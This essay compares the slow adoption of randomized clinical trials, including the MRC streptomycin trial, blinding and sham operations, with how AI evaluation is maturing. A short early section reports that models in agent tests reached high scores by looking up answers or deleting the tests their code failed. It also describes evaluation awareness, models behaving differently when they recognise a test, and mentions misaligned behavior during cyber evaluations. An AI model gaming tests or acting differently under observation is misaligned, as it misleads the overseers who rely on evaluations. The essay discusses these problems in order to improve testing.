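# What the slow adoption of clinical trials suggests about how AI evaluation will mature

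## What are a clinical trial and an AI evaluation, and why compare them?

A clinical trial is an experiment on people that measures what a medical treatment does. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Both help someone decide whether to release a product for general use when nobody can work out its effects from its design alone and its developers usually have a financial stake in the decision. Researchers have regularly used random assignment in trials since the late 1940s, when a British team tested the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis, whereas tests for dangerous abilities in AI models were largely developed in the 2020s.

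### The parts of a clinical trial

Many patients recover without treatment. If a doctor gives a new drug to twenty people and fifteen improve, the doctor has learned little, because some of the fifteen would have improved anyway and the doctor can't tell how many. A controlled trial estimates that number by including a comparison group of similar people who do not get the treatment. They may get usual care or a placebo, which is an inert imitation of the treatment, such as a pill with no drug in it. The choice affects the result. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a widely used checklist for reporting randomized trials, usual care varies between hospitals, and the effect of placebos in osteoarthritis trials depended on whether patients swallowed them, rubbed them in or had them injected.

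If doctors choose who gets a new drug, they may pick the patients they think are strong enough to bear it, so the groups differ before treatment starts. A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance. With enough patients, this makes the groups roughly alike in everything that affects recovery, including things nobody has thought to measure. It also lets statisticians calculate how often a difference of a given size would appear if the treatment did nothing. An older method, alternation, gives the treatment to every second patient, but doctors can then tell what the next patient will get and may let that affect whom they enroll.

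A doctor who knows that the next patient will get a placebo can find a reason not to enroll someone who is very sick. Allocation concealment keeps the next assignment hidden from whoever enrolls patients. A random list does not guarantee this, because doctors may be able to predict what comes next. For example, if researchers keep their groups equal by assigning patients in blocks of eight, four to each treatment in random order, a doctor who knows the block size and has seen the first four patients get the drug knows that the next four will get the placebo. Many trials leave the assignments to a central computer or a pharmacy. Others use sealed envelopes. One team lined its envelopes with foil so that nobody could read the cards by holding them up to a bright light, put carbon paper inside to copy the patient's name onto the card, and filmed the envelopes so that a colleague could check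 the seals afterwards. Trials with poor or unclear concealment report larger treatment effects than trials with good concealment.

After patients are assigned to treatments, blinding keeps patients, doctors or assessors from knowing who got which one, so that their hopes and expectations do not bias what they report. Unlike concealment, blinding is not always possible. For example, no one can disguise whether a blood sample came from the ear or the thumb. Blinding matters most for outcomes that involve judgment, such as pain, and much less for deaths. The phrase "double blind" can mean different things. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a survey of researchers from 200 trials described as double blind, which found 18 different combinations of blinded people.

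A trial with all these protections can still mislead if the researchers decide what counts as success after seeing the data. They therefore define a primary outcome in advance. In a depression trial, they should specify the questionnaire, the change in score that counts (say, a fall of at least half) and the week of measurement, not just "less depression." They should also decide beforehand when they will look at the results, because checking repeatedly and stopping at the first favorable result produces more false positives than the test's stated error rate implies.

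In drug development, companies run the trials and a government agency judges the results. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter described the American process in an episode of Microsoft's 2025 podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*. Phase 1 trials usually test for toxicity in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials test the drug in people who have the disease. Phase 3 trials are large and randomized, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies mostly on them to decide whether the drug can be sold. The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, dose and method of administration.

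### The kinds of AI evaluation

AI evaluation has no single standard form like the randomized trial. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators run on many models. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), explains how to run one. Evaluators define the ability they want to measure, choose questions that measure it, and decide how to word the prompts. They ask the model each question several times, because its answers vary, and then score the answers with a program or a second model, whose scores they check against human ones.

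The rest of this report relies on two terms from the guide. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or property it is named after. A mathematics test that rewards memorizing published answers has little construct validity. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. But evaluators who adjust their prompts on the same questions they report will make the model look stronger than it is, so the guide's rule of thumb is to tune on 70 to 80% of the questions and report results only on the rest.

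In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get the model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. They can adapt their attacks to the model, whereas a benchmark's questions are fixed. But the result depends on the testers' skill, time and access, so a failure to find a weakness is poor evidence that there is none.

An agent task tests a model that acts on its own over many steps, with tools such as a web browser. Evaluators give it a goal inside a sealed-off computer environment and check whether the model achieves it. Checking is hard because models have reached high scores by looking up the answers online or by removing the tests that their code was failing.

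An uplift study measures how much access to an AI changes what people can do, compared with what they could already do with, for instance, an internet search. It is the only one of these methods that closely resembles a clinical trial. It has human participants, and researchers can randomly assign which of them get the AI. Researchers can also hide those assignments from the graders, though hardly from the participants.

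Evaluators can also test the same model for different things. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. A safety evaluation, in the narrower sense, measures what it tends to do, such as whether it breaks into a network when nobody asked it to. Weak elicitation makes capability results unreliable, while tests of tendencies are especially vulnerable to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because the model may then behave differently than it would in use. The distinction is less clear in practice because developers test for dangerous capabilities to make safety decisions.

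Those decisions concern release and safeguards. Several developers have published policies that require stronger protections before release if a model shows a given dangerous ability. In 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms because of its abilities. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners. When Anthropic released the 5.1 versions, it reported the strongest cyber abilities of any of its models so far. Separately, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Under the EU's code of practice, providers of the most advanced models should evaluate each risk they identify and then decide whether it is acceptable.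 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies among the evaluation methods.

### Who has made the comparison

Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) was an early call for more rigor. Apollo, which tests models that other companies build, argued that most scientific and engineering fields begin with exploratory work, move to informal agreement on good practice, and end with formal standards that can serve as a basis for law. Its example was aviation, which it placed in the middle stage from about 1920 to 1950. In a mature field, evaluators could state what a test measures, how much of a model's possible input it covers, whether a rerun gives the same result, and perhaps that the chance of a bad outcome under normal use is below one in 10,000.

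In January 2024 evaluators could do little of this. Apollo cited research in which small changes to a prompt's formatting moved the scores of some openly available models by up to 76 percentage points. It also described how the record on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, changed hands. Google's Gemini Ultra took the record from OpenAI's GPT-4 with a new way of prompting, though GPT-4 was still ahead when both models used a simpler method. Within days Microsoft took the record back for GPT-4 with its own prompting technique. The ranking depended on how hard the testers tried, and although these models are old, the difficulty is general. Apollo's claim about how fields mature has less support, because it rests on one worked example and leaves out any field that tried to become rigorous and stalled.

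*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons about good testing from drugs, cars and aircraft. Measures should track what happens in real use, and testing should continue after release. The paper's medical example is the American database of vaccine side effects, which helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to new dosing advice for boys and young men. Measures should also be revised as understanding grows, much as the idea of a safe car expanded to include pedestrian safety. Testing also needs well-funded institutions. Running one well-known set of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in access fees for the commercial models alone and required 20,000 hours on specialized chips. The paper also lists ways generative AI differs from a drug or a car: it has no single intended use, it can respond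 differently to the same input, and people form long relationships with it.

Microsoft took the comparison furthest into drug regulation. In December 2024 it brought together experts from eight fields, and it published a case study on each. In the pharmaceuticals case study in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Benamouzig and Carpenter describe approval regulation, in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow its release. They argue that drugs, tests and regulators developed together. Carpenter said more bluntly on the podcast that without the FDA's power to refuse, there would be fewer randomized trials and probably weaker ones. This is hard to reconcile with Apollo's sequence, in which the science matures and law follows. If Carpenter is right, AI evaluation may not become rigorous until the law requires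 it.

Microsoft's own summary of the eight studies, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, is more cautious. It describes strict testing before release as a strong assurance of safety, but one that is costly and slow to adapt. It adds that no analogy fits AI perfectly, and that genome editing and nanoscience are instructive because their risks, like AI's, depend on the application. Microsoft has a stake in this conclusion because it sells AI and would be subject to any resulting rules, but its point about applications is fair. By 2026 there was little dispute that better tests were needed. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus across countries and experts that there is a gap to close.

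Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, trace the comparison between clinical trials and AI evaluation to a 2019 article by the philosopher Alex John London. London pointed out that doctors rely on many drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and that trials make this reasonable. Similar testing might justify trust in machine learning, which finds patterns without a theory and without showing its reasoning. Ratti and Zuchowski call this a generative analogy, meaning that it suggests a line of research but makes no predictions. The physicist George Gamow's treatment of the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem in the 1950s proved fruitful, but Lord Kelvin's treatment of atoms as vortices did not. Ratti and Zuchowski note that failures like Kelvin's are hard to find because scientists drop them without writing them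 up, so analogies of this kind probably look more dependable than they are. Medicine's experience can supply hypotheses about what AI evaluation needs, but these have to be tested against evidence about AI. It is harder to say whether that experience also supports a forecast.

### Eight steps

Medicine's way of testing treatments breaks down into eight steps, each of which raises a question about AI.

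1. Fair comparison. Trials compare similar groups of people. A benchmark can give every model the same questions, so unfairness enters elsewhere, through unequal elicitation or the lack of any human baseline.
2. Protection against the tester's bias. Concealment and blinding assume that honest people see what they hope to see. AI developers often choose the prompts, run the tests and grade the results for their own products.
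3. Outcome measures that matter. Drug researchers sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor size in place of the outcome that matters, such as survival. A benchmark score stands in a similar way for useful work or real harm.
4. Ranking of evidence. Medicine has evidence hierarchies, which rank kinds of study by how far their results can be trusted. Someone with a benchmark and an uplift study that disagree needs to know which to believe.
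5. Full reporting. A reporting standard lists what a published study must disclose about its design and results. For an AI model that would include the prompts, the number of attempts and the safeguards in force.
6. Prior registration. A public record, made before a study starts, of what it will measure and how makes it harder to bury a disappointing result. It is a defense against publication bias, the distortion that arises when favorable results reach print more often than others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice for AI too, but describes it as documenting and approving the experiments beforehand, with no mention of a public register.
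7. Independent checking. In AI this falls to third-party evaluators, organizations that test models they did not build, and it depends on how much access the developer gives them.
8. Legal requirement. Under approval regulation a firm cannot sell a drug until it has tested it and a regulator has accepted the results. The question for AI is who can demand a test, and what happens when a model fails it.

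## How did medicine move from doctors' judgment to randomized trials?

The first two of these eight steps, fair comparison and protection against the tester's bias, took medicine about two centuries. Doctors were comparing similar patients by 1747, but until the 1940s they had no reliable way to stop themselves from influencing who got which treatment.

### Early comparisons

In 1747 James Lind, a British naval surgeon, tested six remedies for scurvy on twelve sailors, two to each remedy. He picked men with similar symptoms (rotting gums, spots, weak knees), kept them in the same part of the ship and gave them the same basic diet, so any difference in recovery was most likely due to the remedy. The two men who ate oranges and lemons did best. But with only two patients per remedy, luck could easily have misled him. His result would also mean much less if he had given the fruit to the two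 strongest men, and he never explained how he decided who got which remedy, as the British health researcher Iain Chalmers points out in *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation* (James Lind Library, 2010).

In Paris in the 1830s, the physician Pierre Louis used counts instead of doctors' impressions to judge bloodletting, then a standard treatment for pneumonia. He compared patients bled early in the illness with patients bled later, and found that bleeding did much less good than its supporters believed. But doctors had already decided when to bleed each patient. If they had bled the sickest patients earlier, the two groups differed from the start, and counting more patients would not have corrected for that.

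In 1835, a group of skeptical doctors in Nuremberg came much closer to a modern trial. They tested whether people could feel any effect from a homeopathic solution, a remedy so diluted that critics considered it plain water. They numbered vials of the solution and of a neutral liquid, shuffled them, and gave them to dozens of volunteers. Neither the volunteers nor the organizers knew who had which. The textbook chapter *Randomized controlled trials* describes the test as both randomized and double blind, more than 100 years before the trial usually credited as the first. But the test relied on volunteers to report honestly, and it asked only whether they noticed anything, not whether the remedy cured anyone.

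### Alternation

Doctors who tested treatments gradually took up alternation rather than shuffling, perhaps because patients could see that it was fair. In 1854 the British army doctor Thomas Graham Balfour used it to test whether belladonna, a plant extract, prevented scarlet fever. He divided 151 boys into two groups by taking alternate names from a list "to avoid the imputation of selection." He was worried about both bias and the suspicion of it, and his reasoning required no statistics.

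In a study published in 1898, the Danish doctor Johannes Fibiger used a version of alternation to test diphtheria serum at a Copenhagen hospital. The serum was made from the blood of immunized animals. Earlier studies had compared patients who got serum with patients from previous years, and serum seemed to halve the death rate. Skeptics doubted this because the earlier patients might have been sicker or older. Fibiger thought doctors' choices about whom to treat had also distorted the results. So he gave serum to everyone admitted on alternate days and the usual care to everyone admitted on the days between. Markedly fewer of the patients who got serum died.

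Nobody has found clear signs of bias in Fibiger's trial, but his method left room for it. The day of admission determined whether a child got serum, so doctors knew the treatment in advance. On a day without serum, a doctor who believed in it could have sent a very sick child home for the night and admitted the child the next morning.

### The pneumonia serum trial

In the early 1930s the Medical Research Council (MRC), Britain's public funder of medical research, ran into problems when it organized a four-city trial of another serum, this one for a form of pneumonia. American trials that used alternation had produced encouraging results, but the serum was expensive and tedious to give, and many British doctors doubted it. Chalmers describes the trial in a 2013 history for the James Lind Library.

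London, Edinburgh and Aberdeen agreed to give serum to alternate patients in the order of their admission. Glasgow instead gave serum to patients in one hospital and used patients in another as controls. In Edinburgh some wards did not use serum for part of the trial, so their patients were added to the control group. The results varied widely. Among Aberdeen patients with one type of pneumonia, nine controls died, compared with one patient who got serum. The city's professor of medicine thought that either the serum had worked or the result was luck in a small number of cases. He did not mention that the two groups might have differed from the start.

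The MRC asked a young statistician, Austin Bradford Hill, to review the trial. Evidence had emerged that doctors had deliberately put older patients in the control group, apparently to avoid wasting serum on them. Older patients were much more likely to die of pneumonia, so this made the serum look better than it was.

An invented example shows by how much. Suppose 100 people have pneumonia. Fifty are younger, with a 10% risk of death, and 50 are older, with a 30% risk. The serum does nothing. Doctors give it to 35 of the younger patients and 15 of the older ones, and the rest are controls. The table shows the expected deaths.

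| | Serum | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 35, of whom 3.5 die | 15, of whom 1.5 die |
| Older patients | 15, of whom 4.5 die | 35, of whom 10.5 die |
| All patients | 50, of whom 8 die (16%) | 50, of whom 12 die (24%) |

A useless serum appears to prevent a third of deaths. A bigger trial would not help, because if doctors steered 10,000 patients the same way, the death rates would still be 16% and 24%. The false result would look more convincing, since luck could no longer explain it. Statisticians can correct for age by comparing younger patients with younger and older with older, which shows no difference. But they can only correct for things somebody has written down. If doctors had gone by how frail a patient looked, the records might not have shown it.

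Hill finished his report on December 22, 1933. F. H. K. Green, an MRC official, thought it so damning that he kept it even from the doctors who had run the trial. The MRC has since lost the report, but the historian Joan Austoker read it in the 1980s and noted Hill's complaint that the organizers should have tried harder to make sure the division of patients "really did ensure a random selection." The public version appeared in 1934, and Hill almost certainly helped to write it. It explained well why treated patients and controls must be alike, but it also stated that London and Aberdeen had assigned patients alternately without selecting them by age.

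Chalmers also considers the totals for those two cities, 159 serum patients and 163 controls, incompatible with strict alternation. The totals are weaker evidence against alternation than they seem, because the researchers removed patients who died within 24 hours of admission, and that alone could have produced a difference of four.

The MRC ran no more trials of this kind for a decade. Its next one, published in 1944, tested patulin, a substance made by a mold, against the common cold. Philip D'Arcy Hart, who designed the trial, used four bottles labeled with different letters, two containing patulin and two a placebo. After a doctor confirmed that the patient had a cold, a nurse in the next room handed out the bottles in strict rotation. Neither the doctor nor the nurse knew which letters meant patulin. "We wanted to muddle people up," Hart told Chalmers almost 60 years later, adding that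 the team had confused itself too. The trial hid the assignments, but they weren't random, because rotation follows a fixed order just as alternation does.

### The streptomycin trial

In 1943, researchers at Rutgers University isolated streptomycin, the first antibiotic to work against tuberculosis. The disease killed about 25,000 people a year in Britain. In November 1946, American suppliers offered the British government 50 kg for $320,000, which was far less of the drug than patients wanted. *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (Yoshioka, 1998) describes emergency appeals on the BBC and a black market. Most patients' only hope of getting the drug was through the MRC's research.

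The MRC gave some of its streptomycin, without a control group, to patients with two forms of tuberculosis that were almost always fatal, so survival was enough to show that the drug had worked. Recovery from tuberculosis of the lungs was not enough, because patients often recovered without treatment. Doctors also had a recent reason to be careful in sanocrysin, a gold compound that had been a popular tuberculosis treatment for about a decade from 1925. In 1931 a team in Detroit sorted 24 patients into two closely matched groups and tossed a coin to decide which group would get sanocrysin. The other group got injections of distilled water and did better.

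The MRC therefore wanted controls, which were easier to justify because there was not enough streptomycin for everyone. The committee in charge, which included Hill and Hart, limited the trial to people aged 15 to 30 with recent, worsening disease in both lungs. Patients also had to be unsuitable for the usual operation, which collapsed the diseased lung to rest it.

A patient's doctor sent the details to a central office, where a panel decided whether the patient qualified. The panel had to accept the patient before staff opened the next sealed envelope in the series for that hospital and the patient's sex. The card inside said S, for streptomycin and bed rest, or C, for bed rest alone. Hill had used random numbers to set the order. Neither the doctors running the trial nor its coordinator knew that order, and each envelope showed only a number and the hospital's name on the outside. This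 allocation concealment prevented doctors from steering patients toward one treatment, a problem that had spoiled the pneumonia trial.

The system also protected the trial from requests for favors. When one doctor tried to get a patient in, Hart's secretary noted that an isolated case was out of the question because "we don't decide" who is treated. When a senior physician caught tuberculosis, the MRC found streptomycin for him elsewhere rather than make an exception.

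The one benefit for control patients was that they got a hospital bed sooner than they otherwise would have. Crofton, who coordinated the trial at a London hospital, writes in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004) that neither group knew it was in a trial. There was no placebo, and the two groups usually stayed in different wards, so the hospital doctors knew who was getting the drug. The MRC instead blinded the people who assessed the results. Neither the three specialists who graded each patient's monthly chest X-rays nor the bacteriologists who tested the patients' sputum knew which treatment a patient had received.

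Within six months, 4 of the 55 streptomycin patients had died (7%), compared with 14 of the 52 controls (27%). Crofton reports 15 control deaths, but *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial* (Armitage, 2009) gives the ratio of the two death rates as 3.70, which is correct only if 14 died. Armitage, a statistician who had worked with Hill, also calculated that if the drug had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 trials. X-rays showed improvement in 51% of patients given streptomycin and 8% of controls, according to *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017).

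Much of this benefit did not last. By Crofton's figures, 12 streptomycin patients and 24 controls had died by the end of a year, so deaths in the second six months were almost equal. Crofton saw patients improve on the drug, then get worse as their bacteria became resistant, especially after the fourth month. The MRC had planned six months of treatment but cut this to four. If it had published the six-month results and stopped following the patients, doctors would have greatly overestimated how well streptomycin worked.

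The MRC's next trial tested whether giving patients a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), along with streptomycin would reduce resistance. Kerantzas and Jacobs report that after 120 days, resistance had appeared in 70% of patients on streptomycin alone, but in at most 9% of those on both drugs. Bed rest, the standard treatment that the controls had received, was eventually tested in a randomized trial too. In 1960, Crofton's colleagues in Scotland found no evidence that it helped.

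### Why did Hill use random numbers?

Historians disagree about whether a new theory or a practical problem led Hill and the MRC to give up alternation. The answer is relevant to how other fields might improve their tests.

Some historians credit the randomized trial to Ronald Fisher, a statistician who developed his theory of randomization in the 1920s while working on crop experiments. Harry Marks, for example, called the trial an extension of Fisher's ideas. Researchers use Fisher's theory to calculate how likely a randomized trial's result would be by chance alone. Suppose eight patients enter a trial, a random draw gives four of them a drug, and exactly those four recover. If the drug is useless, the same four would have recovered anyway, and the probability that the draw picked exactly them is 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to choose four people out of eight. This calculation requires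 no knowledge of the patients. Alternation does not permit it, because a given line of patients can be alternated in only two ways, starting with the drug or starting without it.

Chalmers thinks Fisher had little to do with Hill's choice to randomize. He thinks Hill wanted to hide the next assignment, and a random list is harder to guess than a regular one. In a 1988 letter to Chalmers, Hill wrote that he had learned about comparable groups from an older generation of statisticians, and that Fisher may have influenced him later, "but not very much." One of those statisticians was his former boss, Major Greenwood. The biographical study *Major Greenwood (1880–1949)* quotes a book that credits Greenwood and a colleague with discussing random assignment in vaccine trials before Fisher did. Hill's colleague Richard Doll also said that randomization was introduced to control bias and "not for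 any esoteric statistical reason." Doll knew Fisher's work well and still used alternation after the war.

Yoshioka concludes that Hill had wanted comparable groups for years, and that pressure to share out scarce streptomycin fairly gave him the chance to use his method. This fits with Chalmers's account of why Hill proposed the allocation scheme, and it explains why doctors and officials accepted it. When the results came out, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* praised the method because it "removed personal responsibility from the clinician." Yoshioka calls any explanation tentative, because the committee left so little record of its reasoning. The word "random" does not appear anywhere in the MRC's streptomycin files for 1946, and only one letter from that year explicitly mentions the scheme. Chalmers's case also relies partly on what Hill and his colleagues said decades later.

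In 2026 a British mathematician reopened the question in three articles. He agrees that Fisher did not persuade Hill, but he thinks this was partly because Hill did not fully understand Fisher. His main evidence is that Hill and many others mistook alternation for randomness. Fibiger had written that a trustworthy test needed "randomly selected patients," but then said that the only rational method was to treat every second one. The report of a 1938 American trial of cold vaccines said that people were assigned at random, but one of the investigators later explained that they had used alternation. Hill's own textbook, published in 1937, described alternation as "random allotment" and claimed that no bias could enter it, though he had seen it fail four years earlier. The book did not recommend concealed random assignment until 1955.

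Assigning every second patient to a treatment can bias a trial because patients may not arrive in random order. If mothers and children often come to a clinic together and the nurse always writes down the child first, alternation could put most of the children in one group and most of the mothers in the other, even if everyone is honest and no one knows which treatment comes next. Donald Mainland, a medical statistician in North America who had studied Fisher closely, warned about this kind of error in the 1940s and 1950s. He compared skipping randomization because you see no source of bias to trusting that laboratory glassware is clean because it doesn't look dirty.

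This contradicts Chalmers, who wrote in *Why transition from alternation to randomisation in clinical trials was made* (1999) that the streptomycin results would have been just as valid with alternation if the MRC had managed to hide it. The mothers and children example suggests that he went too far. Concealment stops people from steering patients into a particular group, but it doesn't remove patterns in the order patients arrive. Chalmers does have the better evidence on the historical question, and even his critic accepts that a practical problem, most likely the failed pneumonia trial, led Hill to concealed random assignment.

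Hill said he left the word "randomization" out of his textbook because it might scare doctors off, and he wanted them to start with simpler methods. His critic finds this hard to believe, since the same book taught standard errors and correlation, which are harder to understand than randomization. Hill also admitted that the statistics lectures he attended as a young man were over his head. But he may have judged his readers correctly, because many doctors went on using alternation long after 1948.

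## Why did doctors resist trials, and what changed their minds?

Doctors who still used alternation after 1948 at least accepted the need for a comparison group. Others objected to controlled trials altogether, or to the parts that limited their own judgment. Hill answered several of their objections in a 1965 lecture, *Reflections on the Controlled Trial* (1966). By then the method was winning acceptance. Medical journals reported controlled trials every week, and drug salesmen quoted them to doctors. This made it easier for Hill to admit that the critics were sometimes right.

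### Averages and individual patients

Doctors objected that a trial shows which treatment works better on average, while they have to treat individual patients. They were already making this objection in the 19th century, when some feared that outsiders with statistics would come between them and their patients.

Hill replied that an average still helps. In 1954 an MRC trial compared cortisone with aspirin in early rheumatoid arthritis and found little difference in effectiveness for the group as a whole. A doctor couldn't tell from this which drug would suit a particular patient, but he could start with the one likely to cause fewer side effects and switch if it failed.

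In *Well informed uncertainties about the effects of treatments* (2004), Chalmers points out that a doctor's own judgment about a patient usually draws on experience with other patients, so it cannot make the outcome certain for this one either. In effect, the doctor is also using an average, but one taken from memory and without a control group.

A related complaint is that people who volunteer for trials are not typical patients. In *Randomized Clinical Trials Do Not Mimic Clinical Practice, Thank Goodness*, the statistician Harrell (2017) answers that a trial estimates the difference between two treatments, not how patients in general will fare. A drug that cuts the risk of death by a quarter would lower one patient's risk from 4% to 3% and another's from 40% to 30%, so a doctor who can estimate a patient's risk can apply the result. This works only if the drug has the same relative effect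 on both patients.

Often nobody knows whether it does, and here Hill thought the critics had a point. He wanted researchers to record more about each patient and look for traits that went with a good response. But if they check enough traits, they will probably find one that seems to matter only by chance. If researchers test a useless drug in 20 separate subgroups, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one subgroup will seem to benefit. Hill proposed treating such a finding as a clue and testing it in another trial. Armitage suggested giving each patient both treatments several times to see which worked better for that person, but this suits only chronic conditions in which patients return to their original state between treatments.

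### The ethics of leaving treatment to chance

Patients expect a doctor to choose the best treatment for them, but a randomized trial assigns treatment by chance. *Does Random Treatment Assignment Cause Harm to Research Participants?* quotes the charge that random assignment involves an "inevitable compromise of personal care." Withholding a promising new drug from the control group could seem even worse.

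In a 1963 paper on the ethics of trials, Hill argued that a doctor should enter a patient in a trial only if he did not know which treatment would be better for that patient. If he thought one was better, even on thin evidence, he should give it and leave the patient out. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* recounts that two Americans, Shaw and Thomas Chalmers, took a similar position in 1970.

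This rule protects patients, but it also excuses the most confident doctors from testing their beliefs, however weak their reasons. In 1976 Peto and Pike, in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, accepted that a doctor convinced of a new treatment could not ethically randomize his patients. He would have to compare his patients with past ones and try to persuade skeptical colleagues to run a proper trial. Thomas Chalmers wanted researchers to randomize even in pilot trials, when most doctors would not yet have made up their minds.

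The rule causes a different problem once a trial has succeeded. Hill described a Belfast trial of 170 heart attack patients, half of whom received potassium, glucose and insulin. Within 14 days, 11.7% of the treated patients had died, compared with 28.2% of the controls. Hill asked how anyone could ethically repeat the trial, since a new control group would go without a treatment that seemed to more than halve deaths. Yet Peto and Pike warned that a good proportion of the positive results from hundreds of trials were due to chance, so following the rule strictly would mean settling the question on one trial, even if its result was due to chance.

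Another reply to the ethical objection is that untested treatment also does harm. Chalmers (2006) gives the example of Benjamin Spock, whose child-care book had millions of readers. Spock advised parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs, which seemed sensible in theory, but nobody had measured the risk. The advice led to tens of thousands of infant deaths. Researchers discovered the danger mainly by comparing the sleeping positions of babies who died and babies who survived, so the example supports testing in general more than randomization.

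Many patients are still uneasy about random assignment. *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, a 2026 study of people with cancer, describes it as a major barrier to joining trials, because patients prefer their doctors to choose their treatment. They mind it less when they have few other options.

### Blinding and the doctor's honesty

Harry Gold, a cardiologist at Cornell, developed double-blind tests of drugs for angina, the chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, between the 1930s and the 1950s. He found that doctors readily agreed that patients were open to suggestion, but many took offense at the idea that doctors were too. "They regard it as an attack on their character," he wrote in notes for a talk, quoted in the historian Podolsky's *The (Harry) Gold standard*. Gold answered that bias is normal and mostly unconscious, which means that even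 an honest doctor can't correct for a bias he doesn't know he has.

At an international seminar in 1961, British and American speakers urged double-blind trials wherever possible, while speakers from the rest of Europe generally thought it enough that patients not know which treatment they were getting. Donald Mainland, the statistician who had warned about alternation, remarked that many of the British and American "converts" had held the same view as the other Europeans not long before.

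Hill accepted blinding for symptoms such as pain and anxiety, but thought researchers used it too often. A doctor who doesn't know what he is giving can't easily adjust the dose to suit the patient. Two of Gold's colleagues complained in 1958 that researchers were advertising the double blind in the titles of their papers as if it guaranteed the result, though it could not make up for an otherwise poor experiment.

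Gold had a weaker record on the patient's right to know. He said he had never sought consent in 40 years of research, and in the early 1960s he opposed a plan to require it by law.

### Results that contradicted experience

Some doctors ran blinded trials and then rejected the results. In 1955 a New York researcher whose double-blind study had found no effect wrote to *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, arguing that a drug's future depended on what it could do for a general practitioner, "not what it should do on the basis of experiments." A researcher in Miami replied that the validity of the scientific method in medicine was at stake. The New York researcher was right that drugs have to work in ordinary practice, but a general practitioner has no control group to show whether they do.

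Hill showed how much the results of uncontrolled studies and controlled trials could differ. He reviewed research on imipramine, a drug that doctors had begun giving to children who wet the bed. All eight uncontrolled studies were favorable, while six of the eight controlled trials were not. After each disappointing trial, somebody objected that the dose had been too low.

Hill thought the doctors might be right. In one of the more encouraging trials, 23 boys spent 20 days each on no treatment, a placebo and a fixed dose of imipramine. They wet the bed on 71% of nights with no treatment, 70% on the placebo and 47% on the drug. In another trial that favored imipramine, the researchers had based the dose on the results of the first few nights. Many other trials had used a fixed dose, which made blinding easier but may have hidden a real effect. Hill proposed testing what the doctors believed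 from experience in a trial where they would start with a low dose and raise it as each child needed, with a placebo group for comparison.

Hill had less patience with the psychiatrist William Sargant, who wrote that nobody would learn to treat depression from "double-blind sampling in an M.R.C. statistician's office." Hill agreed that trials depended on skilled doctors. But speaking as a patient, he said he felt "more than a trifle depressed" while Sargant gained his long experience partly at Hill's expense.

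Doctors can approve of trials and still trust their own experience more. In a small 2011 survey, *Clinicians' attitudes towards clinical trials of cancer therapy*, 83 of 84 respondents thought that patients got better care in a trial. But 49 of 83 said they were more likely to rely on their own experience when it conflicted with published data.

### Sham operations

Surgeons had an apparently stronger objection to trials, since they couldn't use a dummy pill as a comparison. In the late 1950s, a popular operation for angina was tying off two arteries that run down the inside of the chest wall. According to *The Human Coronary Collateral Circulation, Its Extracardiac Anastomoses and Their Therapeutic Promotion*, the reasoning was that these arteries connect with those of the heart, so tying them off might send more blood there. Early reports described consistent relief.

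Leonard Cobb and colleagues doubted the results, and in 1959 published a double-blind trial with 17 patients, most of them severely limited by angina. *Placebo in Surgical Research* (Hostiuc, Rentea and colleagues, 2016) reports that all the patients had a local anesthetic and a cut in the skin, but the surgeons tied the arteries in only eight of them. Over the next three to 15 months, five of those eight reported significant improvement, and so did five of the nine who had the sham operation. Only two patients improved on exercise tests, and both had had the sham. The doctors had told patients that the operation was unproven, but not that they were in a controlled trial or might get only a skin cut.

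Dimond, Kittle and Crockett got a similar result a year later with 18 patients in Kansas City. *Comparison of Internal Mammary Artery Ligation and Sham Operation for Angina Pectoris* reports lasting relief in ten of the 13 patients whose arteries the surgeon tied and in all five who had the sham operation. One sham patient had been taking 15 nitroglycerin tablets a day for his pain. After the operation he needed about one a week and wrote, "Believe I'm cured." Another said six weeks afterwards that he felt much better, and dropped dead the next day after moderate exertion. Of the 15 patients with lasting relief, 13 still had abnormal heart tracings when they exercised.

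The two trials had 35 patients in total, too few to rule out a small benefit. But supporters of the operation had relied on patients' reports of relief, and a skin cut alone produced such reports just as well.

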